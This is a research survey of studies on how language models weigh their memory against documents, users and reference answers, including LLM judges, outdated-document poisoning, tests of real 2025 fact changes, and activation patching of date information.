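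On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with a random one of the same type. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and the judges' errors were concentrated in wrongly rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. The drop almost vanished when the new reference agreed with the judge's belief, so the judges could do the task and failed because of the conflict.

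Judges were less vulnerable on facts that change quickly, probably because they remember them less strongly. Their judgments about news may therefore be affected less than their judgments about textbook science. But the new references were false even for those questions, so the experiment can't show how often judges reject true news.

Sun, Bai and Dredze suggest that stronger models may make worse judges, since GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop in the memory-only task. This inference is weak because GPT-5.2 relied too much on the passage in that task, while a biased judge relies too little on the reference. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points after a swap. On the science questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points in its ordinary mode and 13.8 when it reasoned first. But telling GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on those questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points,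 so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the loss.

Out-of-date judges can also score wrong answers too highly. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their judge could give a high score to the answer that he "is still alive as of 2025", because that is a reasonable statement based on older training data.

One proposed remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then grade against its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the judge knows the answer and hurts when it doesn't, so it is poorly suited to events after the judge's cutoff. Following the reference strictly can also cause errors, because references can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 correct answers that an answer key had marked wrong. Judges given only the references gave these answers average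 scores of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges also given retrieved facts.

If developers train a model on a judge's grades, the judge's mistakes can spread to the model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) describes a judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, although it could answer 94% of them when it was not allowed to say "I don't know".

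### A document against a user

Users can also contradict a model. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 models respond when their memory, documents and users disagree. (A different Li and colleagues measured cutoffs with financial questions.) The models were two versions of GPT-4o and a range of Llama and Qwen3 models, and the questions covered everyday common sense and school mathematics.

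One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank. Up to two claims about the answer came before the question, such as "The answer is department store, I assume" from a user or "The answer is department store, documents say" from a document. Each question had 13 prompts, which covered no claims, a single right or wrong claim from either source, and every pairing of a user's claim with a document's claim in both orders. The wrong claim was the model's own wrong answer or, if the model had answered correctly, the wrong option it rated most likely.

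To compare the sources, the researchers fitted this formula, in which p is the chance of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = k + m·M + u₁·U + u₂·U·R + d₁·D + d₂·D·S

M is 1 if the model was right without help. U and D are 1 if the prompt includes a claim from a user or a document, and R and S are 1 if that claim is right. The other letters are fitted coefficients. A right claim from a user multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(u₁ + u₂), and a right claim from a document multiplies them by exp(d₁ + d₂). For GPT-4o on common sense, these multipliers were 7.88 and 10.53. The ratio of the user multiplier to the document multiplier is 0.75, and a ratio below 1 means documents have more influence. The ratio covers only right claims, so it doesn't measure which source misleads a model more.

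In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, the ratio was below 1, which indicates a preference for documents over users. The average was 0.895. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, shifted preferences towards documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. The researchers suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources.

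But the preference changed with the order and wording of the claims. On common-sense questions, the user's typical share of the influence was 29.1% and the document's was 21.7% when the user's claim came last. When the document's claim came last, the user's share was 19.9% and the document's was 35.8%. When GPT-4o wrote the claims to fit the question, such as a sentence about revolving doors "according to recent findings", the average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. None of the prompts contained a real document, so the experiment mostly measures how models react to a phrase like "documents say".

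The researchers also tested whether models could tell helpful claims from harmful ones. They called a model "impressionable" if it accepted at least half of the right claims when its own answer was wrong, but kept fewer than half of its right answers against wrong claims. Depending on the questions and the source, 18 to 26 of the 27 models were impressionable. On average, models accepted right claims 78% to 90% of the time and kept their right answers against wrong claims 31% to 41% of the time.

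An "impressionable" model may still tell right claims from wrong ones. One that accepts 90% of right claims and gives up 60% of its right answers does better than chance. The cut-off of one half also separates a model that keeps 49% of its right answers from one that keeps 51%.

Post-training increased the share of right answers that models kept, from 16% to 42% on mathematics but only from 34% to 35% on common sense. The gain on mathematics probably wouldn't carry over to news, because a model can check a sum by working it out but can't check a footballer's new club that way.

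Li and colleagues then trained two models further on a mixture of right and wrong claims. After this training, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its right answers, up from 18%, but accepted only 65% of right claims, down from 92%. The researchers consider this a success because both figures are above 50%. But losing more than a quarter of the corrections it used to accept is a serious drawback for a model that needs to accept new information.

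### Why one deference rate isn't enough

A model's overall rate of deference depends on the mix of passages in the test. In ClashEval, Claude Opus followed the passage 90.1% of the time when only the passage was right and 31.3% of the time when only its memory was right. At those rates, it would follow the passage 84% of the time in a test where nine in ten passages were right, and 37% of the time in a test where one in ten was right.

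Reporting both rates fixes this problem but still leaves out the task, the source of the claim and its position in the prompt. Studies of LLM judges show how much the task matters. Lee and colleagues' judges relied on their memory rather than the reference, while *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found judges that relied far too much on what they were given.

Shah and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether answers cited internet standards that later ones had replaced. The judges could read the title, date and summary of both documents. Some runs also showed them a line from a record of which standards had been replaced, and for 24 of the outdated citations this line wrongly listed the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 citations without the record and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5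 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped all but Gemma regain most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still in force.

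## Facts that changed in 2025: can a model tell an update from a falsehood?

A model that accounts for how likely a fact is to change should give up its memory of a player's football club more readily than its memory of their birthplace. Two groups tested this in 2024 and got opposite answers.

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's confidence, internal representations and response to updates differ between changeable and permanent facts. When prompted with "Imagine that [altered fact]. Then...", models adopted the altered answer more readily for changeable facts. *DynamicQA*, which built a set of questions and gave models Wikipedia passages, found instead that changing facts were harder to correct.

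Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reran both experiments and then tried each method on the other group's facts. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of facts. DynamicQA used Wikipedia edit counts to decide which facts change, so it could class a permanent fact, such as a film's director, as changeable. Jeripity Venkata's count of Wikidata edits has the same weakness. *MuLan* picked kinds of fact that have different answers at different times. On its facts, both methods showed that changeable facts are easier to update. Llama 2 Chat's persuasion score, which measures how far a passage shifts the spread of a model's answers, was 7.1 for changeable facts and 6.0 for permanent ones. On DynamicQA's facts, the scores were 6.6 and 6.9.

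So models seem able, to some extent, to distinguish facts that change from facts that don't. But the altered facts in both experiments were false, so neither experiment could show whether this ability helps a model accept true updates.

### Building a set of real changes

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, used facts that had really changed. They built their data set, WikiRecentChanges, from a 3 December 2025 copy of Wikidata. They chose kinds of fact that change, such as sports teams, offices held and company headquarters, and kept only entries dated 2025. This left 2,380 changed facts, though the counts by type add up to slightly fewer. They matched these with 2,381 facts of more permanent kinds, such as birthplaces, parents and native languages.

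The open model Qwen-3-14B then invented a plausible wrong answer to each question and wrote three or four sentences presenting it as fact. It also wrote the true passages by paraphrasing the subject's Wikipedia page, so that both kinds would read alike.

The paper's running example is the baseball player Juan Soto. The expected behaviour depends on both the fact and the passage:

| | True passage | False passage |
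|---|---|---|
| **His team (changed)** | New York Mets: accept it, because players change teams | Chicago White Sox: changeability gives no reason to reject it |
| **His birthplace (permanent)** | Santo Domingo: agrees with memory | Havana: reject it, because birthplaces don't change |

Wallat and colleagues concentrate on the true passage about the team and the false one about the birthplace. In both, the passage contradicts the model's memory, and the changeability of the fact shows which to trust. (The example is slightly off. In the paper's drawing, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 remembers Soto at the San Diego Padres, but he had left them for the Yankees in December 2023, and he signed with the Mets in December 2024.)

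The division into changed and stable facts is rough. About 27% of the "stable" facts concern citizenship, political party or religion, which people sometimes change. The changed facts include 441 awards, and a new award doesn't make an old one false. When Wallat and colleagues asked Qwen-3-14B which facts were mutable, it classified 85% of the changed set and 32% of the stable set as mutable.

### What the models answered

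The researchers tested eight open models, six of which write out their reasoning before answering. Without a passage, the models with reported results got 33.9% to 57.0% of the stable facts right and 4.4% to 11.5% of the changed ones. Wallat and colleagues attribute the few correct answers about 2025 to changes announced in advance and lucky guesses.

With a passage, the prompt told the models to "critically evaluate whether the context should be trusted" and not to use it just because it was there. The figures are percentages of answers:

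| Model | Changed fact, true passage: gave the new answer | Changed fact, false passage: gave the false answer | Stable fact, false passage: gave the false answer | Stable fact, false passage: gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 17.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 83.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 5.0 |
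| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 11.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5 | 44.7 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.7 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 33.6 |

Gemma and Llama are the two models that don't write out reasoning. The other six gave the correct new answer 51.5% to 83.2% of the time, but they adopted the falsehood about a stable fact 57.8% to 94.0% of the time. Only gpt-oss-120b accepted true updates more often than false claims about stable facts.

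That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some true passages dealt with awards, where several answers are right. The two columns of false answers are easier to compare, because Qwen-3-14B wrote both sets of passages in much the same way. A model that considered whether a fact can change would accept an invented transfer more often than an invented birthplace. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b did, but only by about three points, which means little because the researchers ran the experiment once. The other six accepted false claims about stable facts more often, gpt-oss-20b by 14 points.

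Wallat and colleagues observe that larger models rely more on their memory. When a false passage contradicted a stable fact, gpt-oss-120b repeated its closed-book answer 42.5% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 36.1%, and the four smaller reasoning models 17% to 20%. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B, more than three times as large as gpt-oss-20b, did so only 25.4% of the time. OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models, and something in that training may make them more likely to keep their closed-book answers.

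The paper also reports that knowing the answer beforehand had little effect on whether a model accepted the passage, a single paragraph with no named source. That is roughly true of Gemma and the distilled DeepSeek model, which both adopted the falsehood about 91% of the time when they had known the stable fact and 95% to 97% of the time when they hadn't. But the gap was larger for Qwen-3-8B, at 77.6% and 94.4%, and largest for the two gpt-oss models. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, adopted the falsehood 43.0% of the time when it had known the fact and 77.4% when it hadn't, and gpt-oss-20b's rates were 38.2% and 74.5%.

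This resistance has a drawback, because the two gpt-oss models were also the worst at accepting true updates. When the update was true, at least 31% of gpt-oss-20b's answers differed from the new answer, the invented one and the one it gave without a passage.

### An invented transfer looks like a real one

Six of the eight models adopted false updates more often than they gave the right answer from true ones, and for gpt-oss-120b the two rates were only three points apart. So the models couldn't tell an update from a falsehood in this experiment, and it's hard to see how they could have. One of the false passages reports that Soto joined the Padres after a trade in early 2025, and a model trained up to 2024 has no knowledge that could refute it. The prompt named no publisher, included no second article, and required an answer of a couple of words, which left no room to express doubt.

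Wallat and colleagues put this condition in an appendix because, they say, memory and passage agree there. That is wrong, since a false new team also contradicts the remembered one. But the condition matters less for accuracy than one might expect. Soto's remembered team is already out of date, so a model that answers "Padres" based on the false trade report replaces one wrong answer with another.

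Believing the false passage would do real harm when a player has stayed at his club but an article reports that he has left. The model's memory is right, but the model has reason to doubt it because players can change clubs. WikiRecentChanges has no such case. Its stable set was designed to hold only facts that can't change, which ruled out using EvoWiki, an earlier data set whose stable part includes athletes who hadn't moved. This makes sense for studying whether models reason about changeability, but it means the results can't show how often a model would believe a false transfer rumour about a player who stayed.

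### Three steps in the reasoning

The six reasoning models wrote out their thinking before each answer. Wallat and colleagues used Qwen-3-14B to judge from these traces whether each model had used how changeable the fact was to settle a conflict between memory and passage. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 94% of a sample of 50.

Under the ordinary prompt, the models reasoned this way in at most 1.3% of traces about stable facts and in 2.6% to 35.5% of traces about changed ones. Whether the passage was true made no difference. On changed facts, gpt-oss-120b reasoned this way in 20.0% of traces with true passages and 20.1% with false ones.

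The researchers take the gap between stable and changed facts as a first sign that models handle the two differently. A more mundane explanation is that passages about changed facts usually carry a 2025 date. A model that sees the date may remark that it falls after its cutoff, whereas a passage about somebody's birthplace would rarely prompt one. The judge's instructions count reasoning about the cutoff as reasoning about mutability, although one of their worked examples marks such a remark as not counting.

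To find where the models' reasoning fails, Wallat and colleagues split it into three steps: noticing that the passage contradicts memory, judging whether the fact can change, and acting on that judgment. They checked 1,000 traces from each of two models in each condition. For the stable facts, they chose 500 questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage and 500 that it hadn't.

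| Step | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | gpt-oss-120b, stable fact, false passage | gpt-oss-120b, changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the conflict | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Judged whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Acted on that judgment | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

They conclude that Qwen-3-8B mostly fails to notice conflicts. They consider noticing the conflict and judging whether the fact can change "largely solved" for larger models, whose failures come at the last step.

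The 42.3% for stable facts is better than it looks because the model's memory held only half the answers. If the model detected conflicts only with correct memories, it caught about 85% of those conflicts. That share is lower if it also detected conflicts with wrong memories.

For changed facts, the paper's subject, the rate was 19.6%, but the experiment doesn't show what it should have been because nobody checked how many of the old teams and office-holders gpt-oss-120b could recall. Many of the facts are about little-known footballers and local politicians, and if a player's old club was never in the model's memory, there is no conflict to detect. The 19.6% could be most of the real conflicts or a small part of them, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that detection is largely solved.

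The three steps don't build on each other either. On changed facts, gpt-oss-120b acted on mutability in three times as many traces as those where it noticed a conflict, which would be impossible if each step depended on the one before. A separate prompt judged each step by its own definition, and the looser definitions let in more traces.

The traces probably also came from a prompt that told the models to think about change. gpt-oss-120b used mutability in 20.0% of traces on changed facts under the ordinary prompt and in 60.6% under a prompt that asked for it, which is close to the 62.9% in the table. Qwen-3-8B's figures fit the same pattern. If so, the 79.0% and 90.9% show that the model can judge changeability when asked, but not that it does so unprompted.

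On stable facts, gpt-oss-120b fell from 79.0% at the second step to 3.5% at the third. Some of this drop is reasonable, because knowing that birthplaces never change doesn't help a model that doesn't know the birthplace. When it did know a stable fact, it gave the right answer despite the false passage 56.6% of the time under the ordinary prompt, but it almost never gave the fact's permanence as a reason. Presumably it remembered the answer well enough to reject the passage.

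### Telling the model the date

Wallat and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One added a line with today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff. The other added the same line and told the model to put special emphasis on whether the answer changes over time. The table gives the results for the two gpt-oss models, which changed the most:

| Model and answer | Ordinary prompt | With date and cutoff | With date, cutoff and mutability |
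|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, true update accepted | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, false update accepted | 60.6% | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, falsehood about stable fact accepted | 57.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, true update accepted | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, false update accepted | 44.7% | 54.0% | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, falsehood about stable fact accepted | 58.6% | 59.1% | 62.7% |

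Prompting for mutability raised accuracy on changed facts by 11 and 20 points for the gpt-oss models, so the paper's abstract is too broad when it says that such prompting doesn't improve factual accuracy. The claim is roughly right for stable facts and for the four smaller reasoning models, whose accuracy on changed facts moved by −4 to +7 points.

But acceptance of false updates rose even more, by 13.5 and 24.2 points. The prompts made these models more likely to believe any claim about 2025. With the mutability prompt, gpt-oss-120b accepted true and false updates at almost the same rate. Whether the prompts help overall depends on how much of the retrieved text is false. They would help a product whose search results are mostly accurate, and with gpt-oss-120b that product would do no worse on stable facts.

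A date in the prompt can also make a model perform worse. The standard Llama prompt gives the cutoff as December 2023, followed by today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) replaced today's date with one from 1941 or 1963, found by optimization. Accuracy fell by 18.8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 20.8 points on a test of following instructions. When the cutoff was also moved back to 1900, so that "today" came after it again, the loss on MMLU disappeared and the loss on instruction following shrank to 5.2 points. In the worst cases, 11% to 52% of the outputs refused the task or questioned the date. Four other families of models have a similar pair of lines in their prompts and showed no significant loss. No product would use dates like these, but a model may also dispute a correct date, as Gemini 3 did when users told it the year was 2025.

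Wallat and colleagues then moved both the current date and the dates in the passages into the future, and counted how often Qwen-3-8B reasoned about mutability. The rate fell slightly when the dates moved by one year and rose when they moved by five or ten. They suggest that a model reasons about change when it estimates that its memory is old, but that it may estimate poorly when a memory becomes old. A footballer's career can change a lot in a year, so the rate should not have fallen for the one-year shift.

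Labelling the passage as written in 2023 raised the rate of mutability reasoning on changed facts from 28.1% to 35.6% for gpt-oss-120b, and labelling it as written in 2025 lowered the rate to 20.2%. For Qwen-3-8B, the rate rose from 20.5% to 27.0% with the 2023 label and fell to 11.1% with the 2025 label. On stable facts, the rate stayed at or below 1.5% regardless of the label.

Wallat and colleagues propose that models know things up to the end of 2024 and reject a 2023 document as out of date. But their own list of cutoffs gives the end of 2023 for Qwen-3-8B and June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, which doesn't fit this explanation. The models may also have been reacting to an impossible date, since the passages labeled 2023 describe events of 2025. The test doesn't cover old documents that are correctly dated and were true when written. The fall for 2025 is harder to explain, because a model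 should consider that a fact may have changed when a document postdates its cutoff. However, a clear date may also have been enough for the model to settle the matter without any argument.

### Reading the reasoning for the cause of the answer

Wallat and colleagues conclude that models mention change without it affecting their answers. *BlindToChange* (2026), a later paper on whether AI agents look for changes, summarises the finding as reasoning that is rarely reflected in the final answer.

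The evidence on whether reasoning about change leads to correct answers is indirect. The researchers compared how often models mentioned change with how often they were right over whole sets of questions, but did not compare the answers that followed such reasoning with the answers that didn't. For gpt-oss-120b on changed facts, the share of traces with mutability reasoning went from 20.0% to 60.6% under the mutability prompt, while correct answers rose by 11 points. The connection therefore looks weak rather than absent.

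*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) came closer to a direct test by looking for cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. Eight models answered 200 questions from PopQA with a false document in the prompt. In one version the user challenged the model's earlier answer with "I found a source", and in another the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases a model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other.

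The written reasoning barely differed between paired replies with different answers. After Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says", these pairs averaged 0.784 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for random pairs on different questions. One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the false document called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his comet and his guitar teaching in both replies. In one it allowed that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

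This is a warning to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it trusted a document. But the two prompts asked for different things, and a person could reasonably recite the same facts about Seki and then follow whichever instruction they were given. Jeripity Venkata also removed the phrases most likely to contain the deciding reason. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. In five of its pairs of opposite answers, it cited specific facts when the user had challenged its earlier answer and admitted uncertainty when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge.

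The models' ratings of their own confidence, from 1 to 5, were slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, the ratings tended to be higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

### Closed models and genuine passages

Results on WikiRecentChanges so far cover only open models, the largest being gpt-oss-120b, and the strongest commercial systems may do better. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini, on false documents about psychology, economics and health. In a multiple-choice test, the models mentioned in only about a third of their answers that the document conflicted with what they knew, although every document did.

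Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user, while Claude mentioned it more often to the user than in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often, and GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer most often. Commercial models can therefore still be misled, and some are still held back by failing to notice the conflict. But none of these documents reported a real change, so commercial models' ability to accept true updates while rejecting false claims remains untested here.

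The other weakness is that a language model wrote all the passages in WikiRecentChanges, and each question came with only one. A real search for Soto's team would return several pages, and agreement between independent pages would distinguish a real transfer from an invented one far better than changeability can.

*ViAdminShift* (2026), a question set on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, uses passages that were true as of their dates, taken from old versions of Wikipedia articles where they exist. It also tests whether a model with knowledge of the reform can work out what changed in particular wards. WikiRecentChanges tests only the changed fact, so a model could pass by copying "New York Mets" from the passage and still get a follow-up question about Soto's teammates wrong.

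## Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

For forty years, American courts usually had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. This rule, called the Chevron doctrine after a 1984 Supreme Court case, ended in 2024 when the Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A language model trained since then has probably learned about the change. But older legal guides are still online, and a search engine may return one when a user asks whether courts must defer to agencies. In that case, the model's memory is right and the document is genuine but out of date.

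Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model give up a correct answer. Wallat and colleagues' false passages about birthplaces posed a similar problem, but they had never been true. An outdated document may look just like a current one apart from its date.

### The 317 reversals

The benchmark has 317 questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 on platform policy. In medicine, for example, vitamin D with calcium was once a standard recommendation for preventing fractures, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed it. Each question comes with the current and old answers and a document supporting each.

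The researchers derived these documents from dated official sources, but the models read only a single line, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015:" followed by the recommendation. A real guideline would give reasons and describe the patients it covers. In *Task Matters*, explanations usually made models rely more on a passage, so the measured rates could be too low for real searches. They could also be too high, because a real web page might carry a notice that a newer version exists.

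Most of the paper's best-known figures come from medicine, where the sources are the hardest to check. Ahmed and colleagues saved copies of the source pages for every reversal outside medicine, but their automatic archiving worked for only 39 of the 87 medical pages. For the other 48, they kept the web address and a note of what went wrong.

### Two measures

Ahmed and colleagues call the first measure poisoning. It is the share of correct answers that a model loses when it reads an outdated document:

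P = correct answers lost after reading the outdated document / answers that were correct without it

If a model gets 50 questions right by itself and then gets 20 of those wrong after reading the outdated documents, P is 40%. P excludes questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so it leaves out another kind of harm. In *HoH* (2025), an earlier benchmark of outdated documents, models that had expressed uncertainty often gave confident wrong answers after reading outdated text.

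The second measure keeps the document the same and changes the date that the question refers to:

G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has stopped applying

A 2015 guide to the Chevron doctrine is a good source on the law in 2020 but a bad one on the law in 2026. A model scores 1 if it always follows the guide for questions about 2020 and never for questions about 2026. It scores 0 if it always follows the guide or always ignores it.

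### How often the outdated document wins

The rates depend heavily on the prompt. The table shows P on the medical questions that each model had answered correctly without a document, 53 for Llama-3.1-8B and 51 for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Labelled "most current", no instruction | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 66.0% | 74.5% |
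| Labelled "most current", told to follow the document | 66.0% | 76.5% |

The first row is the fairest test, because the prompt gives only the document's year and its recommendation. With the same neutral wording, Llama lost 15% to 17% of its correct answers in the other three subjects, and Qwen lost 29% to 44%. The prompts in the last two rows told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. A model that does so is obeying the prompt, so these rows are weaker evidence about its judgement, but the user still gets the wrong answer.

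Ahmed and colleagues then ran the last version of the prompt, with both the false label and the instruction, on four open models in all four subjects. The table gives P, with the number of lost answers out of the number that were correct without a document:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
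| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74/83) | 26% (12/46) | 11% (2/18) | 13% (2/15) |

The paper's range of 17% to 91% covers the four open models. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 separately, probably with the same prompt, though they don't restate it. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, so poor medical knowledge can't explain its 74 lost medical answers. Its results in software and platform policy come from 18 and 15 questions, too few to give a useful rate.

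Larger models weren't consistently better at keeping their correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B lost a larger share of its correct answers than the 8B version in medicine and law, but a smaller share in software. All five models did worst in medicine. The template's phrase "Recommended approach" may be part of the reason, because it sounds natural in a treatment guideline but odd in a summary of a court ruling.

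The models almost always accepted current documents. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document for each medical question, again with the instruction to follow it. Without a document, each model had got between 23 and 36 of these questions wrong. The current document corrected 97% to 100% of those errors and never made a correct answer wrong. These figures cover only medicine, although the paper's abstract puts them next to the results for all four subjects.

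The difference between these figures and the 66% to 91% for outdated medical documents is not evidence that the open models partly recognise old documents. The current documents corrected wrong memories, while the outdated ones contradicted right memories. ClashEval found that models are less likely to give up an answer when they are more confident in it, which could produce the same difference even if the models ignored dates. Training methods that push models towards documents would probably raise both rates.

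GPT-4o sorted the models' written answers into current, outdated and unclear, and the researchers counted unclear answers as lost. GPT-4o was right on 92.5% of 200 answers labelled by people, but on only 84% of those about platform policy. The two labellers initially agreed on only 76% of the answers, and a third person settled the rest. Some answers were evidently hard to classify, but leaving out the unclear ones hardly changed the effect of the instruction.

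### One document, two dates

For 50 of the reversals, official sources show clearly when the old recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models the same old document twice, changing only the evaluation date in the prompt from before that point to after it. The models had to choose between the old answer and the new one, so no judge had to interpret their replies.

Two further versions of the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. These are the values of G without any instruction to follow the document:

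| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 7. If the prompt said when the old answer stopped being valid, Qwen switched in all 50 pairs, whether this was written as a sentence or a table. Llama switched in 47 pairs with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

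A low G doesn't show which mistake a model makes. For example, two models can both have a G of 0.12. One gives the old answer 45 times out of 50 before the change and 39 times out of 50 after it, so it trusts outdated documents. The other gives the old answer 9 times out of 50 before the change and 3 times out of 50 after it, so it rejects valid documents.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a stated rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. However, dates alone aren't enough to infer the rule. A guide from 2015 can't mention a ruling from 2024, so a model that sees only the years 2015 and 2026 has to remember that the law changed in between. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so it can't have learned about *Loper Bright*. The researchers chose the 50 reversals for their clear sources, regardless of whether each model knew about the change.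 The low scores therefore reflect both models that don't know about a change and models that know about it but don't use that knowledge.

The first problem is probably large. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models recalled superseded medical guidance only 25% to 54% as accurately as current guidance. Their answers also fluctuated irregularly between neighbouring years, which suggests that they often don't know when a recommendation changed. A date, like the prompts about mutability, can signal that a fact may have changed, but not whether it did.

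Ahmed and colleagues also asked the two smaller models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, given the dates of the source and the question. Qwen2.5-7B called 86 of the 87 up-to-date recommendations current and 76 of the 87 outdated ones uncertain. The researchers stress that it rarely identified the replacement, but it clearly treated the two groups differently, perhaps because of the source's age. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still failed on 36 of 49 questions where it had called the outdated recommendation uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B was a poor detector because it labelled every outdated recommendation superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

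### Swapping the model's internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two larger models to see how the date affects the answer. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. In a technique called activation patching, researchers copy part of this state from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

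*PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example of activation patching. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one internal state from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that state carried the information that mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of many subtleties in applying the technique and interpreting its results.

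In this experiment, the two runs had the same question and old document but different evaluation dates. For each model, Ahmed and colleagues used 20 reversals on which the model preferred the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one. They presumably stated the end of validity in these prompts, since dates alone had changed so few answers. They then copied the model's internal state at the evaluation date from the earlier-date run into the later-date run.

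The models went back to preferring the old answer. The researchers measured the shift in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, where a shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. The swap shifted the balance by 7.82 logits in Llama-3.1-70B, which multiplies the odds by about 2,500, and by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B. Copying the state around the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, shifted the balance by at most 0.04 logits.

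This result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers made the swap at the first layer, where the model's state at a date still represents little more than the date itself. The swap was therefore almost equivalent to changing the date in the prompt, which shifted the balance by 7.78 and 23.07 logits, nearly the same amounts as the swap did.

The researchers traced where in the model the swapped date began to affect the state at the last word of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. In Llama, three-quarters of the effect was present by layer 39 of 80. In Qwen, just over half was present by layer 59 and 80% by layer 63. Most of the early effect came through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words.

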